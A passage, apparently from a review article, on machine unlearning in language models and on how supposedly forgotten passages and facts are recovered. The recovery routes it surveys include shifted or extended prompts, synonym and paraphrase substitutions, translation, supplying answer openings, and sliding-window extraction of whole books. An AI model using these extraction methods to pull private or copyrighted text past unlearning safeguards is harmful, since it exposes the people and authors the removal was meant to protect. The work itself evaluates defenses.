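Most later methods try to make unlearning less destructive. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced NPO as a direct replacement for the gradient ascent loss. It adapts a technique that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but uses only the rejected ones. If r is the continuation's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, the NPO loss is

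(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting chosen by the developer. This loss can't fall below zero, and training slows as it approaches that limit. Compared with gradient ascent, the strength of each step is 2r^β / (1 + r^β). It starts at 1, and with β = 0.1 it drops to about 0.4 once the continuation is a million times less probable than before. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes ordinary gradient ascent, as *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) points out. The slowdown protects the model, but it depends only on the continuation's probability after the prompt used in training. NPO can therefore ease off while other prompts still produce the text.

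SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO that doesn't compare the continuation's probability with its probability under the original model. It divides the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens, so that a long passage doesn't count as forgotten just because long passages have low probabilities. Jha and colleagues used SimNPO to make six models stop reciting chosen songs and books, and found the forget sets with a standard text search. The number of extractable excerpts fell by 21% on average for the chosen works, but it also fell by 23% for works that they wanted to keep.

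UNDIAL trains the model to match a fixed set of next-token probabilities. It computes them by taking the original model's scores for the next token and lowering the memorized token's score by a set amount. Because the target is fixed, the training has a definite end point, unlike gradient ascent.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal states instead of the probability of a particular continuation. When the model reads text from the forget set, RMU pushes the states in a chosen layer towards a fixed random direction, which disrupts the layers that follow. For the retain set, it keeps the states close to their original values. Researchers developed RMU to remove hazardous knowledge, such as information useful for making weapons. It could in principle affect more prompts than a penalty on one continuation, but it too trains only on the wording in the forget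 set.

### PALU and the first tokens of an answer

In January 2026, Zhai, Shao and colleagues introduced prefix-aware localized unlearning (PALU), a method that deliberately narrows the focus of unlearning. In *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, they argue that if a model can't produce the first few tokens of a sensitive text, it won't reach the rest. The "prefix" is the opening tokens of the sensitive text, which the model generates, rather than the prompt.

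PALU uses a language model to mark the sensitive parts of each answer, such as a name or a place, then trains against only the first three tokens of each part. The loss excludes the remaining sensitive tokens, and a KL term keeps predictions for ordinary words close to those of the original model.

At each of the three positions, PALU takes the K tokens with the highest scores in the original model and minimizes

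(1/K) × Σ (zᵢ − c)²

where zᵢ is a token's current score and c is the average score across the whole vocabulary. Zhai and colleagues used K = 5,000. This pulls all the likely tokens towards the same low score, so that none stands out. They chose this approach because lowering only the memorized token can promote a synonym. If the memorized word has a probability of 90% and a synonym has 6%, removing the first and sharing out its probability in proportion raises the synonym to 60%.

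On the TOFU benchmark of invented authors, Zhai and colleagues compared PALU with a version that trained on every token of the answer. They tested statistically whether the unlearned model's answers differ from those of a model retrained without the forget set. A p-value near zero indicates a clear difference. For Llama-2-7B, the p-value was 0.71 with the first three tokens, 0.63 with all tokens and 0.11 with three random tokens. For the larger Llama-2-13B, training on all tokens did slightly better than training on the first three, at 0.58 against 0.50. Differences between p-values this high mean little, so training on the first three tokens seems to work about as well as training on the whole answer on this test.

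PALU also did well on MUSE, a benchmark that uses real news articles and books. On the books, it lowered the model's verbatim memorization score from 0.997 to 0.205, close to the 0.145 of a model retrained without the books. NPO lowered the score only to 0.601, and SimNPO to 0.236.

A prompt that already includes the first three tokens would start beyond the point where PALU intervenes. Some evidence suggests that the effect reaches further. When Zhai and colleagues measured how many tokens of the TOFU answers each model predicted from the true text before them, Llama-2-7B scored 59% after PALU and 67% after retraining, but Llama-3.1-8B scored 65% and 62%. However, most sensitive parts of TOFU answers are only two to six tokens long, so three tokens cover at least half of each. In a memorized newspaper article, three tokens would cover only the first two or three words, and a prompt can start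 from any line.

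## Prompts that slide along the passage

Someone who has part of a memorized text can make many prompts from it by starting or stopping at different words. Huang and colleagues tested their three unlearned models with such prompts. They moved either the start or the end of the 50-token prefix used for unlearning further along the passage, then checked whether the models produced the missing text. They call these altered prompts position perturbations.

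### How the prompts are built

Let x₁, x₂, … be the tokens of the passage, n the length of the original prefix, and t a limit that the researchers choose. The prompts are

{x₁ … xₙ₊ᵢ : 0 ≤ i ≤ t} ∪ {xₙ₋ᵢ … xₙ : t ≤ i < n}

The left expression gives extended prompts, which contain the whole prefix and up to t tokens of the true continuation. The right expression gives shortened prompts, which drop tokens from the start of the prefix but keep at least the last t + 1.

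Huang and colleagues used n = 50 and t = 20, which gives 21 extended prompts of 50 to 70 tokens and 30 shortened prompts of 21 to 50 tokens. Both counts include the original prompt, so each passage has 50 different prompts. These are also called sliding-window prompts, although one end of the window stays fixed. The team made about 1,000 altered prompts per passage in all, and made the rest by replacing words in the prefix.

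One of the shortened prompts recovered the blockchain string that gradient ascent had partly hidden. The original prompt contains the end of a different random-looking string, then the label "uncleHash" and the first eight characters of the target string. When the team removed the first five characters of the prompt, which belong to the other string, the model wrote all 56 remaining characters of the target correctly.

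An extended prompt recovered a notice from California court opinions. The original prompt ends with "not certified for publication", and the true continuation soon refers to "rule 8.1115(b)". After gradient ascent, the model continued correctly as far as "rule 8." but then wrote "coli", followed by made-up text. When the prompt extended through "rule 8.11", the model completed the number and the rest of the notice correctly.

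### Getting past a displaced token

The court notice illustrates why extended prompts work. Suppose unlearning makes another token more probable than the correct one at only the fifth position of a 50-token continuation. Each of the other 49 tokens is still the most probable one given the true text before it. With the original prompt, greedy decoding gets four tokens right and the fifth wrong, so the exact match length is four. The model then generates the remaining tokens from text that no longer matches the passage.

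| Tokens added to the prompt | Correct tokens the model then generates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 45 |
| 6 | 44 |
| 20 | 30 |

A prompt extended by five tokens contains the displaced one, so the model generates the other 45. Longer prompts also work, because they only add tokens that the model would have generated anyway. The limit t matters if unlearning displaced later tokens too. For example, if it had displaced the 30th token, the best result would be 24 tokens, since no prompt in the set reaches beyond the 20th.

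In this example the last 45 tokens were never hidden. The original test stopped before it reached them.

Neuron pruning produced a similar case with Shakespeare's first sonnet. Given the original prompt, the pruned model wrote a line of its own and then repeated a saying about travel. When the prompt included two more lines and the start of a third, the model completed the remaining text correctly, from "flame with self-substantial fuel" to "Thyself thy foe". This prompt adds more than 25 tokens, beyond the stated limit of 20, so it illustrates the method but doesn't seem to belong to the set of 50.

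A longer prompt also gives the model more context, which tends to make memorized text more probable. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) reports this for three models with prefixes of 32 to 128 tokens. An extended prompt may therefore restore a token that unlearning only slightly displaced, even if the prompt ends before that token.

### Why a shorter prompt can work

Shortened prompts end in the same place as the original, so they can't skip over a displaced token. They also contain less information about the passage, so it seems odd at first that they would recover anything.

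But unlearning changed the model's parameters to make the continuation less probable after one exact prefix. Removing the start of that prefix changes the states the model computes from the remaining words, so the parameter change may no longer be enough to keep the memorized token from being the most probable. The blockchain string is especially likely to survive unlearning in this way. It is a constant that the cryptocurrency Ethereum uses in every block without "uncles", which are valid blocks left out of the main chain. It probably follows many different strings in the training data, so the model's prediction of it should depend little on the one in the original prompt.

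For other texts, the start of a prompt can matter a lot. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 83 billion tokens, including book excerpts repeated a set number of times. Each excerpt was 8,192 tokens long and exactly filled the context window, the text a model processes at once. The largest model trained on 500 of the excerpts 128 times each. When prompted with the first 50 tokens of each excerpt, it reproduced the next 8,000 perfectly for 248 of them.

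Recall fell sharply when the prompt started 64 or 128 tokens into the excerpt instead of at its beginning. Longer prompts helped but never fully made up for the missing start. These models had not undergone any unlearning, so a prompt that omits the start of a passage can fail even when the passage is still fully memorized.

The size of this effect may be partly due to how Xu and colleagues arranged the training data. Every copy of an excerpt began at the start of the context window, so its first tokens were always a reliable cue. Copies of a popular web page or poem usually begin at different points in the window, so a model trained on them would probably depend less on one starting position. When Xu and colleagues hid the special token that marks the start of a document from their smallest model, it recalled somewhat more from prompts that started later, but still less than from prompts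 that started at the beginning.

### How much text came back

For each passage, Huang and colleagues recorded the best result from any position prompt. The original prompt is one of these, so this score can't be lower than the original score. The table gives the average exact match length, out of 50 tokens, over 90 passages, with the spread after the ± sign.

| Method | Original prompt | Best position prompt |
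|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 ± 18 | 35 ± 15 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 ± 20 | 36 ± 16 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 ± 4 | 14 ± 8 |

The wide spreads mean the results varied greatly between passages. If the spreads are standard deviations, as is usual, the averages are accurate to about two tokens, so the increases of 16, 13 and 10 tokens are much too large to be sampling noise.

The averages understate the effect on the passages that unlearning had hidden. After either gradient ascent or sparse fine-tuning, the models still recited 22% of the passages in full, so those passages couldn't improve. The increases must come from the other 78%, which gained on average about 20 tokens after gradient ascent and about 17 after sparse fine-tuning.

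Using position prompts and reworded prompts together raised the share of passages recovered in full after these two unlearning methods from 22% to 56%, or from about 20 of the 90 passages to about 50. Huang and colleagues don't give a separate figure for position prompts or say whether tokens supplied in an extended prompt count towards the match.

The pruned models recited much less, but sliding the prompt still more than tripled the average length they recited. Sliding helps by finding the longest stretch that the model can recite without an error. Given the true text up to each point, these models correctly predicted about three in four tokens. If the errors fell at random, the longest error-free stretch beginning within the first 21 tokens of the continuation would average about eight tokens. The measured average was 14, which suggests that the errors cluster, leaving longer stretches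 intact between them, or that some of the altered prompts corrected errors.

### Supplying the start of an answer

The same weakness affects models that have unlearned facts instead of long passages. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had learned about the 200 fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark. They made it unlearn ten of those authors, then tested it on questions about an author's full name.

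One question asks for the name of an author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. The answer in the training data repeats most of the question, in the form "The full name of the fictitious author born in…", and ends with the name Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. After enough unlearning, the model no longer gave the names when prompted with only the questions. The team then added the answer to the prompt up to the word "is", just before the name. With this prompt, the model gave the full name in about 90% of cases, regardless of the number of unlearning steps. There were apparently only ten questions, one for each author, so 90% probably means nine names.

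The added words give the model almost no information beyond what is in the question. They help because unlearning had mostly suppressed the opening of the answer. To measure this, Yoon and colleagues split each answer into template tokens, the standard phrases that recur in many answers, and keyword tokens, which make up the name. They divided the average loss on the template tokens by the average loss on the keyword tokens. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, which means that the model was losing the standard phrases faster than the names. This is probably because many of the training examples used for unlearning contain the same phrases, while only a few contain each name.

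If this explanation is right, more varied training text should help. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-4o to reword the questions in many ways before unlearning, and in their examples the answers stayed the same. Rewording made the questions less similar, character by character, to a set of standard name questions about other authors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity fell from 0.45 to 0.22. After 25 steps of unlearning with the new questions, supplying the opening of the answer recovered 30% of the names. In the later tests it recovered none, and the ratio of the two losses settled near 1.

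PALU trains against the first three tokens of each sensitive phrase. This prompt stops just before the name, so PALU would act on the tokens that come next.

Planted text provides similar but weaker evidence. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) describes a test on models that had unlearned canaries, which are artificial strings that researchers insert into training data to look for later. Unlearning had made the strings much rarer in the models' ordinary outputs. But when the prompt contained the first six tokens of a string, the models still favoured the rest of it more than those outputs would suggest. The paper does not count this as proof of memorization, because the test lacked comparisons with scrambled openings or openings from a different author.

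### Extraction likelihood, an earlier measure

Researchers had varied the length of the prompt before. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, were among the first to use gradient ascent to make language models forget chosen passages. To check the result, they introduced a measure called extraction likelihood. For a passage x of T tokens, it is

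EL_n(x) = (1 / (T − n)) × Σ OVERLAP_n(f(x_{<t}), x_{≥t})

where the sum runs from t = 1 to t = T − n. Here x_{<t} is the part of the passage before token t, f(x_{<t}) is the text that the model generates from it, and x_{≥t} is the true remainder. OVERLAP_n is the share of n-token sequences in the generated text that also occur in the true remainder. Jang and colleagues used n = 10 and passages of 200 tokens, so the measure averages the results of 190 prompts, each one token longer than the last. Read literally, the formula makes the first prompt empty.

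They considered a passage forgotten when its extraction likelihood was no higher than the average for text the model had never seen, which was about 5% for GPT-Neo models. They also required the model's next-token prediction accuracy on the passage to fall to the level for unseen text, about 30% for the smallest model. Gradient ascent on 32 passages at a time reduced the extraction likelihood of GPT-Neo 1.3B from 67.6% to 1.9%, below its threshold of 5.7%.

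Extraction likelihood would easily detect a single displaced token near the start of a passage, because nearly all the longer prompts would recover the rest. It is much less sensitive to a short memorized stretch in the middle. Suppose a model can reproduce only tokens 101 to 120 of a 200-token passage, and only when the prompt ends just before or partway through them. Twenty tokens are enough for a postal address, but they would raise the score by only about 0.4 percentage points. Huang and colleagues record the best result instead of the average, so they would report a match of 20 tokens.

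Every prompt in the formula begins with the first token of the passage. Gradient ascent, as Jang and colleagues used it, lowers the probability of each token after these same prefixes. Their measure therefore tests many prompt lengths, but it never tests prompts that start partway through the passage, a case the training did not cover.

### Windows over a whole book

A book contains thousands of passages, and how well a model recalls the opening may not indicate how well it recalls the others. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to search all of a book's passages and applied it to 200 books and 14 models that anyone can download. The study measured memorization and did not test unlearning.

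Each window contains 100 tokens. The first 50 are the prompt and the other 50 are the target. Each new window starts ten characters after the previous one, so neighbouring windows overlap almost entirely. *The Great Gatsby*, with 270,870 characters, yields about 27,000 windows. The researchers overlap the windows because they usually don't know how developers divided a book for training, and a passage may be easy to extract from one starting point and hard from another.

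Cooper and colleagues used probabilistic extraction instead of generating text from every prompt, and counted a target as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. They mapped the book by giving each character of text the highest probability of any target that contains it. They also calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that lie in at least one target above a chosen probability.

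Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of the first Harry Potter book. Coverage was about 96% at a probability threshold of 0.1% and 43% at a threshold of 50%. For *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel whose author was suing the model's developer, Meta, coverage was below 0.4%. An average over random text would have hidden this contrast, because the team could extract only about 0.6% of sequences from the same model in a random sample of the dataset that contains both books.

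The maps also show that memorization varies widely within a book. The seven largest models had all memorized the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, around characters 170,000 and 480,000. Both contain famous quotations that many websites repeat, so the models may have learned them without the book. A prompt from the first page would not reveal them. The models reproduced little of David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly* except the copyright notice, so a test that used only that page would greatly exaggerate how much of the play they had memorized.

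Prompt length also affects the map. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Some text was not recovered at any prompt length, including a long section of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, although the model had memorized most of that book.

To check whether longer prompts make any text predictable, Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on books published after the Llama models were trained. In one novel from 2025, they found nothing above the threshold except the copyright notice and popular quotations, even with 800-token prompts. Every other target had a probability below 10⁻¹³ percent.

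A map made from short windows doesn't show that the whole book can be extracted as one continuous text, so the team tested this with Harry Potter. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it generate 50 tokens at a time with beam search, which keeps several likely continuations at each step and picks the most probable one at the end. Each new piece was added to the prompt, and once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, the program dropped the oldest tokens. From then on, the model was continuing only its own output. It tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the program inserted the next chapter heading. The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

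If a developer had suppressed a single page, this process would probably have failed there, but anyone with a few lines from the next page could have restarted it.

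## Prompts with words replaced by synonyms

Huang and colleagues also made prompts, which they call semantic perturbations, that keep the full prefix but replace one word with a similar one. The idea came from the Dursley openings. Before unlearning, a reworded prompt often triggered the same passage, so it might still do so after unlearning has suppressed the passage under the original wording.

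### How the prompts are built

Let x₁ … xₙ be the prefix and S(xᵢ) a set of words similar to xᵢ. The prompts are

{x₁ … sᵢ … xₙ : 1 ≤ i ≤ n, sᵢ ∈ S(xᵢ)}

so each one replaces a single word and leaves the rest unchanged. The team used ChatGPT to propose about ten similar words for each word in the prefix, and treated a run of digits or characters as a word. A 50-token prefix has at most about 50 words, so this should give no more than 500 prompts. Huang and colleagues report about 1,000 altered prompts per passage, of which only 50 are position prompts, so some words probably had more than ten substitutes.

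A synonym prompt ends where the original prompt ends, so unlike an extended prompt, it can't supply a displaced token. If the original prompt yields four correct tokens and a synonym prompt yields 30, the model generated the fifth token itself, so that token must have become the most probable one again. Longer matches from synonym prompts are therefore direct evidence that the suppression depended on the wording of the prefix.

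### Results on the three unlearned models

The table gives the average exact match length, out of 50 tokens, over the same 90 passages as before. Each passage's score is its best result from any synonym prompt.

| Method | Original prompt | Best synonym prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 ± 18 | 31 ± 21 | 12 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 ± 20 | 34 ± 21 | 11 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 ± 4 | 11 ± 10 | 7 |

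Huang and colleagues summarize the gain from their altered prompts as 10 to 15 tokens. This is close to the 10 to 16 gained with position prompts, but too high for synonym prompts, which gained 7 to 12.

The standard deviations suggest that synonym prompts tend to recover either most of a passage or very little. After gradient ascent, their scores averaged 31 on a scale of 0 to 50, with a standard deviation of 21. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is about 24, which occurs when every passage scores either 0 or 50. The best position prompts averaged 35 with a standard deviation of 15, so more of their recoveries were partial. The synonym prompts' pattern fits how they work, since a synonym prompt has to restore the first displaced token before its score improves.

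One success among hundreds of prompts is enough for a high score, and Huang and colleagues don't report how often a single replacement works. For neuron pruning, the number of attempts might explain the whole gain. The pruned models still predicted about three in four tokens correctly when given the true preceding text. If errors occurred at random and independently for each prompt, the best of 15 attempts would average 11 tokens, the same as the measured result. Prompts that differ by one word will mostly produce the same errors, so hundreds of them are equivalent to far fewer independent attempts, but that number could easily be 15.

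### A blockchain string, a court notice and a sonnet

Huang and colleagues published one synonym prompt for each of the three passages they used to illustrate position prompts. None of the replacements is a synonym of the word it replaced.

In the blockchain example, the altered prompt changes "5" to "105" in two places in the random-looking string before the target, and the model then writes the target correctly to the end. It is hard to say what would count as a similar word here, since neither string has a meaning. The printed prompt also lacks the first four characters of the original. Removing the first five characters was enough to recover the string in the position test, so the change to "105" may have contributed nothing.

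The California court notice begins "NOT TO BE PUBLISHED IN OFFICIAL REPORTS". The altered prompt changes this to "stay PUBLISHED IN OFFICIAL REPORTS", which reverses the meaning. The model then completed the notice, including the rule number it had got wrong with the original prompt. The rest of the prompt was unchanged and still had an earlier mention of rule 8.1115, so it contained plenty of clues to identify the notice.

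In Shakespeare's first sonnet, "thereby" became "thereThrough", probably because the program replaced the letters "by" with the synonym "Through". The pruned model then produced the correct next line, "His tender heir might bear his memory", and the first word of the following line. After that it wrote "you" where Shakespeare has "thou", and invented the rest. The match was roughly a dozen tokens long, about average for this method.

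The odd prompt also affected the unpruned model, which wrote "light'ning fires" instead of "light's flame" and then returned to the poem. Some errors after unlearning may therefore come from the altered prompt. A fair comparison would give the same altered prompts to the model before and after unlearning.

### Similar meaning or any change

These three examples weaken the idea that synonym prompts work because they preserve meaning, though they can't represent tens of thousands of prompts, and many of the other replacements may well be ordinary synonyms. The shortened prompts recovered text without replacing any words, probably because any change to the prefix can weaken the suppression. If synonym prompts work for the same reason, a typo could work as well as a synonym.

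The meaning of the replacement words probably still matters to some extent, because before unlearning, prompts altered with related words triggered the passage more often than prompts altered with random ones, though Huang and colleagues give no figures. A successful prompt has to be close enough to the original to trigger the passage but different enough to avoid the suppression.

Testing random replacements on the unlearned models would separate these two effects. Researchers would replace the same words with random ones of similar length and frequency, make the same number of prompts, and run them on the model before and after unlearning. Suppose the share of prompts that trigger a passage falls from 80% to 20% for synonyms and from 40% to 10% for random words. In both groups, a quarter of the prompts that worked before unlearning would still work. Similar meaning would then help the model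 recall the passage but would not help overcome the suppression. If instead 20% of the synonym prompts and almost none of the random ones worked after unlearning, the suppression would depend on meaning.

Huang and colleagues don't report this control for their unlearned models. Its result would matter to a developer who wants to fix the problem, because if any change of wording is enough to recover the text, adding synonyms to the unlearning data wouldn't cover misspellings, odd spacing or missing words.

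### Reworded questions about unlearned facts

Other researchers have reworded whole prompts, but mostly to test whether a model can still state a fact. Reciting a passage is a different task because the model must produce dozens of tokens in the right order, and one wrong token ends the match. A factual answer only needs the right name or date, in any wording, and the model can sometimes guess it. Success rates on one task are therefore weak evidence about success rates on the other.

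Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested 13 unlearning methods on reworded questions about the Harry Potter books and TOFU's invented authors. They conclude that the methods typically erase only the exact wording used for unlearning. They also tested related questions, since a model that has unlearned who Prince Charles's son is should also fail when asked about the son of Charles Philip Arthur George, or about Prince William's father. The unlearned models tended to keep the target facts in their middle layers, where Huang and colleagues had found the abstract states that trigger recitation.

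Rewording a question can also make it harder for a model that has not unlearned anything. In *SAUL*, Choi, Yang and Park (2026) used a GPT model to reword the TOFU questions, telling it to preserve the meaning, change the sentence structure and copy no more than three words in a row. They asked a Llama model with 1 billion parameters both the original and reworded questions, and used GPT-5.1 to judge the answers. The table gives the share of correct answers for the smallest forget set (40 questions).

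| Method | Original questions | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| BLUR | 36.0% | 49.0% |
| PDU | 8.3% | 36.7% |
| SAUL | about 1% | 1.5% |

PDU makes the model forget as much as possible without letting its performance on the retain set fall below a limit. SAUL does the reverse: it trains on the retain set and pushes against the forget set only while the loss there is below a chosen threshold. BLUR gives priority to forgetting and then tries to restore other abilities. (Choi and colleagues give SAUL's first score as 0.01. This is probably a fraction, because averaging 40 questions over five runs can't produce 0.01%.)

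Rewording weakened PDU more than is apparent from the raw scores. The model after PDU correctly answered a tenth as many of the original questions as the model without unlearning, but almost three quarters as many of the reworded ones. After BLUR, the model scored practically the same as the model without unlearning.

SAUL resisted rewording much better, but so did simpler methods in the same test. A baseline that used separate optimizers for forgetting and retaining scored 0.5% on the reworded questions, and versions of SAUL without its main components scored 1% or less. The resistance therefore doesn't seem to come from anything specific to SAUL's design. It was also incomplete by one measure, as the average word overlap between SAUL's answers and the correct ones rose from 0.02 to 0.13 on the reworded questions, with large differences between runs.

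PDU and BLUR also left the most correct answers on the original questions. When Choi and colleagues used a forget set of 400 questions, PDU reduced the share of correct answers to 0.9% on the original questions and 1.3% on the reworded ones. Rewording may therefore matter most when a method has only partly suppressed the original answers. A larger forget set also contains more varied questions, which could help for the reason Yoon and colleagues found when they reworded questions before unlearning.

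### Which kinds of rewording work best

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, built a benchmark that covers 174 combinations of language and script and 25 types of paraphrase, including a control that leaves the question unchanged. A paraphrase might replace a word with a synonym, switch from active to passive voice, or turn a question into a request. The team used GPT-5.4 to paraphrase TOFU questions. They ranked the types by how often each one made the correct answer more probable than another type did for the same question.

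After unlearning with SimNPO, paraphrases that changed a modal verb, such as "can" or "might", won 68% of these comparisons. The two kinds of synonym replacement won 47% and 46%, and changes in word order won 42%. These figures only compare paraphrases with one another and don't measure the share of answers the model gave.

Much of this ranking existed before unlearning. Modal verb paraphrases had already won 78% of comparisons, so their advantage shrank. The win rates for synonym replacements also fell, from 52% and 53%. The rate for paraphrases that changed the type of sentence rose from 54% to 58%, which suggests that the unlearning carried over to them less well. Replacing a word with a synonym is therefore not an especially effective way to get around unlearning for TOFU facts, although a single replacement can recover a whole memorized notice.

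The difference between two wordings can still be large. After unlearning, the model assigned the correct answer a length-adjusted probability of 0.83 when the request began "Tell me the full name of the author", but 0.62 when a question gave the birth date and birthplace in the opposite order.

### Changing the language or script

Translation replaces every word of a question while preserving its meaning. For each translated question, Skow and colleagues measured how much of the model's access to the answer remained:

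R = (p_U − p_O) / (p_FT − p_O)

Here p_FT is the average probability of the correct answer before unlearning, p_U is that average after unlearning, and p_O is that average for a model trained without the forget set. If these are 0.85, 0.25 and 0.05, then R is 0.25, so unlearning has removed 75% of what the model gained from training on the facts.

The team trained models from three families on the facts in one language, then used unlearning in the same language until at least 95% of that knowledge was gone. The table shows the average amount that unlearning removed. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

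| Method | Original language | Question translated | Question and answer translated | Other languages with at least 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 91% | 82% | 30% |
| GradDiff | 100% | 96% | 111% | 71% |
| RMU | 100% | 91% | 64% | 18% |

When only the question was in another language, most of the unlearning carried over, so even a complete change of wording does not always escape it. When the answer was in another language too, far more access remained after SimNPO and RMU, probably because the forget set contains each answer in only one language and its translation uses different tokens. Values above 100% mean that the answer became less probable than in a model that never saw it, and they can hide failures in an average. In the worst language for each model, GradDiff still left 26% of the access on average, and RMU left 75%.

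A test in Hindi gave a very different result when only the question was changed. Skow and colleagues unlearned facts using questions in Romanized Hindi, which uses the Latin alphabet, and answers in the usual Devanagari script. For one question about an author's genre, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.54 to below 0.001. When they asked the same question in Devanagari, the probability fell only from 0.98 to 0.96.

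The pattern held beyond a single question. Over 16 runs, unlearning raised the loss on the answers much more when the test questions were in the script used for unlearning. The difference was 6.05 for SimNPO and 8.26 for RMU, and a difference of 6 corresponds to a probability about 400 times lower. The questions had the same words and meaning in both scripts but different tokens. Skow and colleagues take this as evidence that unlearning suppresses particular forms of a question rather than the knowledge behind them.

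That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the good results for translated questions. The two experiments also used different stopping rules, since the Hindi runs stopped after a fixed 100 steps instead of continuing until 95% of the access was gone. Together, they suggest that unlearning sometimes, but not always, carries over to different tokens with the same meaning, so researchers have to test each case.

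Unlearning in more languages closes many of these gaps. In models that had learned the facts in six languages, 55% of generated answers fully revealed the facts after unlearning in English alone, compared with 14% after unlearning in all six. However, the share of gibberish answers rose from 3% to 17%.

### Filters that recognize a reworded question

Some of the most consistent results under paraphrase come from methods that don't change the model's parameters. *ICCU*, by Pan and Wang (2026), sorts the forget set into topics and uses a language model to write a refusal rule for each. An embedding model, which represents texts with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, then checks whether each incoming question is close to any of the topics. If it is, a language model reads the relevant rules and decides whether to refuse.

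Pan and Wang compared ICCU with a classifier trained on labelled questions. The table shows how many questions about two unlearned TOFU authors each method refused.

| Version of the questions | ICCU | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.5% | 100% |
| Reworded in English | 95% | 95% |
| French | 97.5% | 80% |
| Portuguese | 95% | 32.5% |
| Russian | 100% | 20% |

The classifier did as well as ICCU on English paraphrases but failed on most of the Portuguese and Russian questions. Testing paraphrases only in English would have missed this weakness. Pan and Wang attribute ICCU's success to its multilingual embedding model. However, ICCU wrongly refused 12% of the Russian questions about the other authors, compared with 7.5% of the original questions.

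*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar check to decide when to change the model's internal states. If a question is close enough to the forget set, the paper's method, GUARD-IT, turns the states in one layer away from the direction associated with that topic. Original and reworded TOFU questions produced identical curves for forgetting, fluency and general performance across a range of settings.

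The check may rely mostly on names and other topic words. In a separate test on the original questions, Turani and colleagues replaced their embedding model with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, and got similar results. A reworded question about an author usually still has to contain the author's name or date of birth. A prompt for a memorized article has no such required words, since it can start from any line.

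Both teams acknowledge that the unlearned facts remain in the model's parameters, so a copy of the model without ICCU's rules or GUARD-IT's intervention would answer the original questions again.

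## What a recovered passage proves about removal

A passage has been removed if no prompt extracts more of it from the unlearned model than from a model that never saw it. Suppose an unlearned model fails on the original prompt, then writes out the passage after someone changes a word. This shows that unlearning didn't remove the passage only if a model that never saw it would have written less of it from the same changed prompt. That model might have matched some of the text by luck, with help from the prompt, or because the text is predictable.

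### The best of a thousand prompts

Huang and colleagues gave each unlearned model one original prompt per passage and about 1,000 altered ones, then scored the altered prompts by their longest match. This favours the altered prompts even if changing the wording does nothing to weaken the suppression. If each prompt independently has a probability p of recovering the passage, the probability that at least one of N prompts recovers it is

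1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.5%, a single prompt will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 prompts will succeed 99% of the time.

Partial matches also get longer. If a model predicts each token correctly with probability q, the chance of at least k correct tokens in a row is q^k, and the longest match over N independent prompts averages

Σ [1 − (1 − q^k)^N]

with the sum running over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The table uses two values of q for GPT-Neo 125M, the model in the stress tests. It predicts about 30% of tokens in text it has never seen, and about 75% of tokens in the target passages after neuron pruning.

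| Independent prompts | Longest match if q = 30% | Longest match if q = 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 tokens | 3 tokens |
| 10 | 2 tokens | 10 tokens |
| 50 | 3 tokens | 15 tokens |
| 1,000 | 6 tokens | 26 tokens |

A set of prompts that differ by one word is equivalent to far fewer independent tries than it has prompts. If the 1,000 prompts fell into 20 groups that each gave a single output, the longest match at 75% would average 12 tokens instead of 26. For the pruned models, the number of tries might explain the gains from both position prompts and synonym prompts, since the best of the 50 position prompts averaged 14 tokens and 50 independent tries would average 15.

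Taking the best of many prompts exaggerates how much a change of wording helps, but it rarely produces a long match to a passage the model hasn't memorized. It can't explain the results for gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, where the best matches averaged 31 to 36 tokens. On ordinary unseen text, the best match from even 1,000 independent tries would average only about six tokens.

Reporting the share of prompts that succeed would make the comparison fairer. But the best result still matters if an attacker can recognize it. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hacker who can check credit card numbers elsewhere. Someone looking for an unknown street address might have no way to tell which of 1,000 outputs was right.

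### Text supplied by the prompt

An extended prompt contains up to 20 of the 50 tokens that unlearning was supposed to hide. If those tokens counted towards the match, every passage would score at least 20. The pruned models averaged 14, so Huang and colleagues must have counted only the tokens the model wrote.

This also means that an extended prompt can't score the full 50, assuming the team stopped counting at the end of the continuation. In that case, the full recoveries must have come from shortened or reworded prompts, which contain none of the continuation. Continuation text in the prompt therefore doesn't explain why the share of fully recovered passages rose from 22% to 56% after gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning.

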